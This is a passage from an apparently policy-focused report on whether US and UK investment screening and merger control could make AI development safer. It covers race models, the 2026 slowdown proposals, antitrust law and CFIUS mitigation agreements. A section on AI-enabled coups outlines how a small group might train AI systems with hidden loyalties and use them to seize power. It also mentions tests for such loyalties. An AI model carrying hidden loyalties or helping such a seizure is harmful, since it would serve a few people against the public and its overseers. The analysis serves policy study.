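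The court held that Ralls had owned the property under state law from the day it completed the purchase, and had not given up its rights by failing to file with CFIUS. The Constitution therefore entitled it to due process before the government took the property. The government must tell the buyer of the official action, show it the unclassified evidence behind the action and let it rebut that evidence. The government could withhold classified evidence, and the court could not question the president's judgment that the deal was a threat. A buyer whose deal is blocked before it closes might have a weaker claim, because it does not yet own the property.

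Ralls and the government settled in 2015, so no court decided whether the wind farms threatened national security. A president who blocked a deal to win concessions in trade talks could follow the same steps and leave the buyer with little to challenge. Takiguchi wants Congress to let courts set aside decisions that exceed or abuse the president's authority, with cases on economic sanctions as a model for how much courts should defer to the president.

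A newer case may clarify what counts as showing a buyer the evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026) describes a dispute over Jupiter Systems, an American maker of video display equipment used by the military. The Chinese company Suirui bought Jupiter in 2020 without notifying CFIUS. Trump ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter in July 2025, and the Justice Department sued in February 2026 because Suirui had not complied.

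Suirui and Jupiter argue that CFIUS gave them only a summary, although the Ralls decision entitled them to the unclassified record. The department replies that only the appeals court can hear that objection, even when a company raises it in its own defence. In May 2026, the trial judge put Jupiter under an independent manager while the case continues.

### Who is most exposed

CFIUS is the most exposed of these bodies to political pressure. The president makes the final decision, can negotiate trade or investment at the same time, and does not have to defend the security judgment in court. The secrecy that McCusker (2025) criticises also makes favouritism hard to detect when CFIUS clears a deal. A buyer who is refused can demand the process set out in Ralls, but a rival or a member of the public usually does not learn enough about an approval to object.

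British investment screening is nearly as exposed to political pressure because a minister makes the decision, though judges can review it. In the FTDI case, the judges gave great weight to the minister's security judgment while criticising the reasons given.

In American merger control, the main danger of political pressure is leniency. The Justice Department's leaders can overrule their staff and settle or drop a case, but they would need a judge's agreement to block a deal for political reasons. The European Commission's members are politicians too, and Washington can threaten their countries' exports, but they must publish reasons that companies can challenge in court. Britain's CMA has been better protected in its second-phase cases, which independent panel members have decided, and it would lose some of that protection if the government goes ahead with its plan to replace them.

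## Whether dispersing computing power would make AI safer

Even without political pressure, a reviewer would have to decide what to aim for. Splitting up control of compute would limit the power of large companies, but whether it would make AI safer depends on which danger is being considered. Four safety goals can conflict: avoiding a race in which developers cut safety work, preventing criminals and terrorists from misusing AI, stopping one company or government from gaining unchecked power, and keeping developers few enough to supervise.

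The answer also depends on who is merging. Blocking a merger between two leading AI developers leaves one more developer competing. Blocking one between two chipmakers or cloud providers preserves a supplier, which increases the number of developers only if newcomers can then get chips they could not get before.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

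A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. Here e is enmity: at e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When µ is high, skill mostly decides the race, and when µ is low, a team can win by skimping on safety.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster whenever the team wins, which happens in one race out of n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

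s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build AI first, each choosing how much safety to give up for speed without knowing any team's capability. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e × n), or zero if µ is at least e × n, where n is the number of teams, µ is how much capability matters relative to cutting safety, and e is how much each team minds a rival winning. With µ and e both set to 1, the chance is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. A team's carelessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins, which happens less often in a crowded race, but each cut in safety still improves its odds of winning by just as much.

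Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster at full enmity (e = 1):

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 10 | Five teams, µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
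| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually make a disaster more likely, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks with safety, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be a weak one. Knowing more about rivals generally increases the danger, because a leader that sees a close competitor has a reason to neglect safety.

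Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which is close to the opposite of what merger control usually does. But in their no-information formula, enmity (e) and the number of teams (n) affect risk only through their product, e × n. A policy that turned five commercial competitors with an enmity of 0.4 into two hostile national champions with an enmity of 1 would therefore leave the risk unchanged.

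The effect on safety also depends on which teams merge. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity, which has a value of 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6. If two followers pooled their chips and engineers and cut the gap to 0.2, the leader's safety level would fall to 0.2. A competition authority would probably welcome that merger because it would create a stronger challenger.

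These results depend on the strong assumptions that the race happens once, the winner takes everything and no regulator gets involved. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that they also assume a disaster is equally bad for every team.

### What later models change

*To regulate or not* (2019) drops the assumption that a disaster would affect everyone. In its model, developers that ignore safety move faster, but only they risk losing what they have gained. The model fits a faulty product better than an AI that nobody can control.

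Economists disagree about whether a shared danger makes anyone slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a player loses as much in a catastrophe whether it waits or its rival does, so the size of the loss doesn't affect the decision and players race anyway. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust their speed continuously, and find that a higher risk of disaster, faster progress in safety and more patient firms all favour slowing down. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder in their model, whereas ignorance makes the race safer in the 2013 model. This is probably because a firm in a continuing race can respond when it sees a rival slow down.

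Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on a continuing race. The model covers a "takeoff period", in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. A slower lab knows more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it may lose the market to a rival. It accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least:

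N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and π is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's value. With three labs, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3 per cent a month. If all labs were under a common rule, the hurdle would be 0.25 per cent a month, because no lab could gain on another.

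In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. A binding common rule would cut the three-lab figure to 6 per cent. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, so these figures are illustrative. If the risk with three racing labs is 25 per cent instead, a common rule cuts it to about 4 per cent. In both cases, the rule reduces the risk far more than removing one competitor would.

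Gan assumes that each extra lab brings its own compute, but deal review would more often divide the same chips among more owners. In the model, research speed varies with the square root of compute, so a lab with a quarter of the chips would move half as fast at any given level of capability. By Gan's formula, its takeoff period would last about 27 months instead of 18 if it still spent half its compute on research. Competition would probably make it spend more than half, which would remove some of the extra time. Gan cites Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that when more labs split a fixed pool of resources, a larger share goes to speed.

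Extra time matters because safety research has to keep up with AI capabilities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a developer stays safe only while its AI is below the limit of capability it could handle safely. Racing makes it harder to stop at that limit and gives researchers less time to raise it.

If racing were the only danger, reviewers should be more willing to let leading developers merge, especially when the merger would widen the leader's lead. The racing models don't support letting chipmakers or cloud providers merge. Researchers could test the effect on developers by measuring how long each one spends on safety tests before releasing an AI model, and whether that time shrinks after a rival's release. They would also need to check whether developers spend longer on these tests after buying a competitor.

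### The slowdown proposals of late 2026

Developers could also slow down without merging. Anthropic's chief executive called for this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and could outrun people's ability to control it. Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an agreement with authoritarian governments. He wrote that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support.

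On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project's estimate was much less encouraging. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. The group thought this estimate slightly too low. Anthropic did not stop its other research.

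Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The waits have a limited effect because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

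Gan's results also suggest that one lab can't do much alone. If one of three labs slowed to the pace of a common rule, the other two would cut the share of compute they spend on research only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction from binding all three to the rule.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to slow down. But Lifland doubts that any purely American slowdown would be long enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China.

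### Why a joint slowdown raises cartel law

An agreement between competitors to develop AI more slowly looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing and most output limits almost automatically, and judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs their good and bad effects on competition.

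Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists agreements that limit technical development as an example of those it prohibits. Companies can defend such an agreement if it improves products or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & antitrust*, examined 14 ways AI developers might cooperate and concluded that several could infringe Article 101.

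In American courts, a safety motive does not by itself justify an agreement to limit competition. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price. The society said that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied, in effect, that Congress had chosen competition and that a defendant could not argue that competition itself was harmful. An AI company that defended an agreement to slow development by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. It would do better to show that the agreement helped competition, for example by setting a testing standard that customers could trust.

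Plaintiffs in an antitrust suit accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, and the Trump administration has called the request "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. As of early December 2026, no public report showed that the government had granted an exemption.

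Official guidance is also missing. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They were still working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance instead. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. One warned that industries had often used safety as an excuse for standards that kept competitors out. Another thought agencies had neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh lost competition against safety.

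The lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law lets companies do more joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust exemption suggests. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, for example, courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and standard-setting. In September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety audits and regular meetings on standards. The accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so Gan expects it to leave the race unchanged.

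Without a legal limit on the pace of AI development, merger control conflicts with cooperation on safety. Reviewers object to some mergers because a few companies can collude more easily than many, particularly if each can see what the others are doing. The same conditions would make it easier for developers to agree on a slowdown and enforce it. If ten developers each had to check on every other, there would be 45 pairs to monitor, compared with three pairs for three developers. A legal limit would avoid most of the risk of a slowdown being treated as a cartel, because companies would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement.

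### Misuse and supervision

A terrorist who wants help from AI needs only one capable model with weak safeguards, so more developers mean more chances that one of them will provide it. A 2020 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) counted 72 projects in 37 countries to develop artificial general intelligence, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these projects probably had too little compute to be dangerous, but that limit would disappear if chips were cheap and widely available.

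Other arguments weaken the case for keeping computing power concentrated. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can run the model, and a strict cloud provider can't later withdraw it. If everyone relied on one model, a single way of getting past its safeguards would work everywhere. The EU's top antitrust official also thinks competition reduces AI risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

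Gan finds that if every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. But the same publications could help people misuse the technology, so slowing the labs this way could work against preventing misuse.

To prevent misuse, deal review should lean slightly towards fewer frontier developers. For cloud providers, a reviewer should care more about whether the buyer checks its customers than about size. Records of real attacks would be the best evidence. They would support concentration if attackers mostly used models from small or new developers, but reducing the number of developers would do little good if attackers mostly used the market leaders' models.

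Supervision is also easier with fewer developers, because qualified inspectors are scarce. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the law to require outside evaluators at every frontier company, but a very large company might be able to ignore them. Once several companies have such evaluators, researchers could compare how much access each team gets and how often each company fixes the problems its evaluators find. If the largest companies did worst, the case for concentration would be much weaker.

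### How AI could concentrate power

The race model counts only disasters. If the winner's AI worked perfectly and let its owner rule everyone else, the model would record a success. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) take up this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse to help or warn others.
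2. AI becomes able to do much of their work, so a leader needs fewer willing people.
3. The leader makes these systems loyal to one person or a small group, either openly or through hidden training that outsiders do not notice.
4. The group keeps the most capable systems for itself and uses them for strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design.
5. It overthrows the government, or a group already in office removes the remaining checks on its power.

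Compute matters most for keeping a decisive advantage, because the number of AI workers a group can run depends on its chips. If all models were equally efficient, a company with half the world's AI compute could run as many AI workers as everyone else combined. It could also assign more of them to improving AI, so a small lead might grow quickly.

Dispersal gives other companies and governments the means to notice and resist. It also creates more groups that might try to seize power. If each of n groups has a small chance a of trying in a given year, and an attempt succeeds with probability w, the yearly risk is roughly:

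n × a × w

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a is 1 per cent. If two groups each have a 50 per cent chance of success, the yearly risk is about 1 per cent. If ten groups each have a 5 per cent chance, it is about half a per cent, but at 10 per cent each, the risk is the same as with two groups. Dispersal reduces the danger only if it lowers each group's chance of success by a larger factor than it increases the number of groups.

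Dispersing computing power seems likely to make AI safer when rivals have AI of similar quality and enough chips to run it. It is less likely to help when the threat comes from a government, which could take control of several companies at once. Ten small companies under one government may be a weaker check than three in different countries.

To prevent a seizure of power, reviewers should discourage mergers between leading developers and stop any chipmaker or cloud provider from gaining the ability to cut off every developer but one. The most useful evidence would be how fast developers' leads over their rivals grow as AI takes over more research. Amodei observes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that none has exclusive access to the most powerful AI yet. Tests for hidden loyalties also matter, because one large developer would be less dangerous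 if auditors could reliably find them.

A merger between two of three leading developers would be the hardest case. By Gan's figures, going from three developers to two would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, about a third of what a common rule would achieve. But it would leave only one rival to check the merged company, and an authority would struggle to split that company up later. A government that can bind all three developers to a common rule should therefore block the merger. If it can't, it has to compare the danger of a faster race with the danger of a company that nobody can restrain, and no published model yet measures both.

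## Whether approval conditions could impose safety duties

Reviewers can attach conditions to the deals they approve. If those conditions could include safety duties, such as protecting model weights or testing for dangerous capabilities, deal review could make AI safer without changing how many companies develop it. CFIUS has the most relevant experience because its mitigation agreements already govern how companies handle technology, staff and data for years after a deal closes.

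### How a mitigation agreement works

The Treasury and at least one other agency with an interest in the case negotiate the agreement with the companies and then monitor it. CFIUS can use conditions only after determining that other laws don't give the government enough power to address the risk, that the conditions will resolve the risk, and that officials can verify compliance.

The terms depend on the risk. The 2025 agreements that CFIUS describes include limits on sharing intellectual property and requirements to maintain separate computer networks and keep certain facilities in the United States. Some restrict communication between the company and its foreign investor. Others require the company to keep supplying the government for a set period.

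People inside the company do much of the daily checking. A security officer oversees compliance, and a security director may sit on the board. In the strictest cases, a proxy holder represents the foreign investor, who becomes completely passive. CFIUS expects these people to act in what they reasonably believe is the national security interest, and to meet officials without anyone else from the company present. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators in AI companies is similar, except that the evaluators would examine the models rather than the investor's access to them.

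CFIUS cleared 15 of the deals notified in 2025 with a mitigation agreement, about 7 per cent of full notices. Counting temporary measures and conditions on abandoned or prohibited deals, it used conditions in 25 cases. The table compares its monitoring in 2025 and 2024, using Mondaq's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report* for the 2024 figures.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements and conditions in force at year-end | 242 | 234 |
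| Terminated during the year | 25 | 23 |
| Site visits | 79 | 40 |
| Civil penalties | 5 | None disclosed |

This reverses a long expansion. According to Freshfields' *After the mitigation boom*, the number of mitigation agreements in force rose from 166 in 2020 to 246 in 2023. Most bind investors from allied countries, because CFIUS generally doesn't trust Chinese investors to comply. The Trump administration dislikes open-ended agreements, and most agreements let the parties end obligations that are no longer necessary. Freshfields, which advises investors, calls the outdated ones "zombie" agreements and encourages clients to seek their termination.

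Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the committee's approach to enforcement as "less strident". Site visits fell, perhaps partly because of funding lapses and staff shortages. MLex (2026) asks whether companies will keep complying if inspections decline.

### Penalties

CFIUS issued only two civil penalties from its creation in 1975 through 2022, according to the U.S. Treasury's *CFIUS Enforcement*. It then became much more active, and its 2024 penalties totaled nearly $88 million, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*.

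CFIUS's record penalty is the $60 million that T-Mobile, the German-controlled phone company, paid in 2024 for breaching an agreement it had signed as part of its purchase of Sprint. Between August 2020 and June 2021, T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and was slow to report some incidents. It blamed technical problems in combining the two companies, Insurance Journal (2024) reported. The penalty was about 0.3 per cent of the $23 billion deal.

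Another 2024 case is more relevant to AI companies that rely on a board committee for safety. A company paid $8.5 million after its majority shareholders removed all its independent directors, which left it without a security director or a working security committee.

A company has a financial reason to obey a condition if:

q × F > c

A company can expect to profit from breaching a condition if the breach saves it more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. CFIUS made 40 site visits in 2025 for roughly 240 agreements. If visits were the only check, the chance of being caught would be about one in six, and a breach that saved $20 million (an invented figure) would be profitable unless the penalty exceeded $120 million, twice the record. In practice, officials also rely on audits and security officers, and can impose penalties as large as the value of the deal, go to court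 for an injunction, or reopen the review.

### What merger remedies show about promises

Competition authorities have studied their own approval conditions more openly. Structural remedies need little supervision once the sale is complete. Behavioural remedies are closer to safety duties because the company has to keep a promise.

Kwoka (2020) argues in *Conduct Remedies, with 2020 Hindsight* that the promises companies make to win merger approval often fail because they require a company to act against its own interests. When Ticketmaster merged with the concert promoter Live Nation in 2010, the companies promised not to make venues use Ticketmaster in order to get Live Nation's concerts. The Justice Department later said they had repeatedly broken this promise. The companies argued that it barred them only from withholding all their concerts, so they could still withhold some. The department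 tightened the wording and added a monitor, but did not fine the companies.

Restrictions on sharing information can also be weak. After buying the flight-data company ITA in 2011, Google could move an employee who knew rivals' secrets to any job, as long as the employee hadn't deliberately memorised them. A foreign investor's director who has seen an AI company's research plans would be just as hard to police.

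The statistical evidence is mixed:

- Kwoka (2018) compiled about 50 studies of past mergers. Prices rose by an average of 16.0 per cent after mergers with behavioural remedies and 7.1 per cent after those with divestitures. Vita (2018) disputes this meta-analysis. Authorities may also use behavioural remedies in different kinds of cases, which would distort the comparison.
- The FTC (2017) found that its remedies for vertical mergers had all worked. But there were only four with behavioural remedies, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Issues Report Evaluating Merger Remedies*. If such remedies work 70 per cent of the time, four successes in a row would still happen 24 per cent of the time.
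- The CMA's *Merger remedy evaluations* (2023) reviewed 23 British cases and found that behavioural remedies carried "significantly higher risks" than structural ones. They had a somewhat better chance in industries that changed slowly, and benefited from an industry regulator or outside monitor.
- A study for the European Commission found that two-thirds of purely behavioural remedies were partly or completely ineffective, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Fixing the fix?*. It covered cases about companies' conduct, not mergers.

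Structural remedies can also fail. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) describes a study of 48 American actions against completed mergers. In 44 per cent of cases, the divested assets were no longer in the market two to four years later.

None of these studies measured safety, but Kwoka's explanation suggests which safety duties would work best. An AI company already wants to stop thieves from copying its weights, so a security condition mostly requires it to do more of something it values. Under a limit on training, it would lose customers and have a strong reason to look for loopholes. Behavioural remedies are also poorly suited to AI because it changes quickly and most countries have no established regulator for the industry.

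### Safety as national security

American law leaves the meaning of "national security" fairly open. *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers*, the section of the U.S. Code that governs CFIUS, says the term includes homeland security. Besides the factors it lists for CFIUS to consider, the section allows any others that the President or the committee finds appropriate.

Theft of model weights fits easily within CFIUS's remit, because CFIUS already tries to keep foreign investors away from sensitive technology and Executive Order 14083 names both AI and cybersecurity. Dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design biological weapons, also fit if the investor could obtain them.

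Loss of control over an AI system could also harm national security, but that danger would exist whoever owned the developer, and CFIUS can only address risks that arise from the deal. Its regulations require it to consider the threat from the foreign investor, the weaknesses of the American business that the investor could exploit, and the consequences if it did.

CFIUS could get around this if the investor itself made an accident more likely. In 2018, the Treasury objected to Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm partly because it expected Broadcom to cut research spending. By the same reasoning, officials could object to a foreign buyer that planned to cut an AI developer's safety team. They would need evidence about that buyer, so the argument wouldn't support a safety duty in every deal.

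Legal scholars have reason to worry about stretching the term "national security." Eichensehr and Hwang, whom Takiguchi cites, warn of "national security creep" in company deals and the uncertainty it causes. But a broad reading might well survive in court. Takiguchi also cites research showing that courts review a president's use of powers granted by Congress much less closely than an agency's. A doubtful safety condition would therefore be hardest to challenge if imposed by presidential order, though weak review wouldn't make it lawful.

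### Safety as competition

Competition law covers quality as well as price, and safety can be part of quality. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the Supreme Court listed safety among the things that competition improves. If two AI developers competed to offer businesses the most reliable model, an authority could argue that a merger would weaken their incentive to keep improving reliability.

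This argument covers only safety that customers want and would switch suppliers to get, but the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have been the developer's customers. It also assumes that competition makes products safer, so an authority that thought racing made AI more dangerous couldn't use it to justify slowing the merged company down.

Merger remedies also have to address the harm to competition. Under its *Merger remedies* guidance, the CMA considers whether a behavioural remedy would restore the rivalry that a merger removes, which a promise to test models wouldn't do. The guidance also warns that a duty to give access on "fair and reasonable" terms may be too vague to enforce, and a duty to carry out "adequate safety testing" would have the same problem.

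The FTC faced a similar question in 2007, when it cleared Google's purchase of the advertising company DoubleClick. It considered whether the deal would reduce competition over privacy and found too little evidence that it would. It said it had no legal authority to impose privacy conditions unrelated to antitrust, and that regulating just one company's privacy practices could harm competition. The same reasoning would probably rule out a general safety duty.

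British ministers could, with Parliament's approval, add AI safety to the public-interest grounds for intervening in mergers, as they did with financial stability in 2008 and public health emergencies in 2020. China's merger law is already broad enough that its market regulator, SAMR, has used it to impose unusual conditions on Nvidia.

### A foreign fund buys 15 per cent

Suppose a foreign state fund pays $6 billion for 15 per cent of an American company and gets one of its nine board seats. The company trains advanced models on a large cluster and rents out spare capacity.

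CFIUS would first have to establish jurisdiction. The U.S. Code defines control as the power to decide important matters, which one board seat in nine probably doesn't give. The seat could still give CFIUS jurisdiction over the stake, but only if the company's business was sensitive enough, for example because it handled critical technology. The rules define critical technology largely by reference to export controls, and the Commerce Department dropped its controls on model weights in November 2026. A company that merely bought its chips from Nvidia might therefore fall outside the rules. The company in this example is assumed to design its own export-controlled chips as well, so CFIUS can review the deal.

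The new risks come from what the fund could learn, whom it could help and how it might use its influence. CFIUS's power to impose each condition depends on that condition's connection to one of these risks.

| Condition | Connection to the fund | Could CFIUS impose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the fund's staff away from model weights and secure the systems that store them | The fund could copy the weights or help someone else do so | Yes |
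| Keep access logs and let outside auditors inspect them | Officials need them to check the first condition | Yes |
| Check customers for links to the fund or hostile states | The fund could steer computing power to its partners | Probably, where export rules leave a gap |
| Bar the fund's director from decisions about safety staff and model releases | The fund could press the company to take more risks | Probably, with evidence of that risk |
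| Test models for dangerous capabilities before any release | The danger exists without the fund | Probably not |
| Limit the computing power used to train a model | The company could train the same model without the fund | Probably not |

The first two are close to terms that CFIUS already uses. The customer checks are harder because CFIUS must first find that other laws are inadequate, and the November export rule already covers large amounts of computing power for Chinese customers. CFIUS would have a stronger case for checks on customers from other countries with close ties to the fund.

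A narrow testing duty might also be lawful. CFIUS could require the company to test a model for cyber or biological capabilities before letting the fund's staff use it, because the results would show what to withhold from them. CFIUS would struggle to justify requiring the same tests before a release to American customers.

The best argument for a training limit is that the danger arises from the deal, because the fund's $6 billion would pay for the larger training run. But an American investor could pay for the same run, and the danger would not depend on the fund's intentions.

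The company might accept the doubtful conditions anyway. If testing cost $10 million a year, refusing it would make little sense with $6 billion at stake, and a company that has agreed to a condition rarely sues over it. Nippon Steel, for example, accepted a government veto over changes to US Steel's name. Officials could obtain safety duties this way, but they would be threatening to refuse approval to get something Congress hadn't authorised.

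### An American fund buys the same stake

If an American pension fund bought the 15 per cent stake and took the same board seat, CFIUS would have no jurisdiction and could impose none of the six conditions, even though the company's models would be just as dangerous and its weights just as attractive to thieves.

Merger control wouldn't supply the missing safety duties. A pension fund doesn't compete with an AI developer, so its purchase would probably raise no competition concern. If the buyer were a rival developer, the FTC could demand limits on sharing information or make the buyer give up the board seat. Those conditions would protect competition between the two companies but wouldn't require either to secure its model weights against outsiders.

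British ministers could call in either purchase under the National Security and Investment Act (NSIA) if the stake gave the buyer material influence over the company. They would still have to identify a national security risk arising from the deal, which would usually be harder if the buyer were a domestic pension fund.

### Conditions and general rules

Even lawful conditions would miss a developer that builds its own data centres with American money, however dangerous its models are.

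Conditions also differ between rivals. In the example, the company with the foreign investor would pay for audits that its competitors could avoid. That extra cost might be tolerable for security, but if a condition limited training, the competitors could move ahead, as they do in Gan's model when one lab slows down alone.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to learn from the agreements. White & Case's *CFIUS Announces Enforcement Updates, Including Details on Large Penalty Assessments* notes that CFIUS may reveal more when a company has already made its agreement public, as T-Mobile had. In most other penalty cases, the Treasury doesn't name the company. Researchers therefore can't compare companies with and without a particular security condition.

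Supporters can reply that conditions on individual deals may lead to general rules. Freshfields points out that newer rules now cover several risks that CFIUS used to handle through agreements. Since April 2025, a Justice Department programme has restricted transfers of Americans' bulk personal data to countries of concern, whether or not there is a deal. The Commerce Department can also restrict technology from suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. This shows that the government can replace company-by-company conditions with general rules, though it doesn't prove that the agreements led to those rules.

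Weight security could develop in the same way. From a few agreements, officials would learn which access logs are useful, what an inspection costs and where companies find loopholes. They could then write a standard for every large developer. A company already bound by such conditions might support the standard, since its rivals would have to meet it too. General model testing is a much poorer candidate, because CFIUS probably couldn't impose it in even one agreement. It would have to come from new legislation or from voluntary commitments such as the White House accord.
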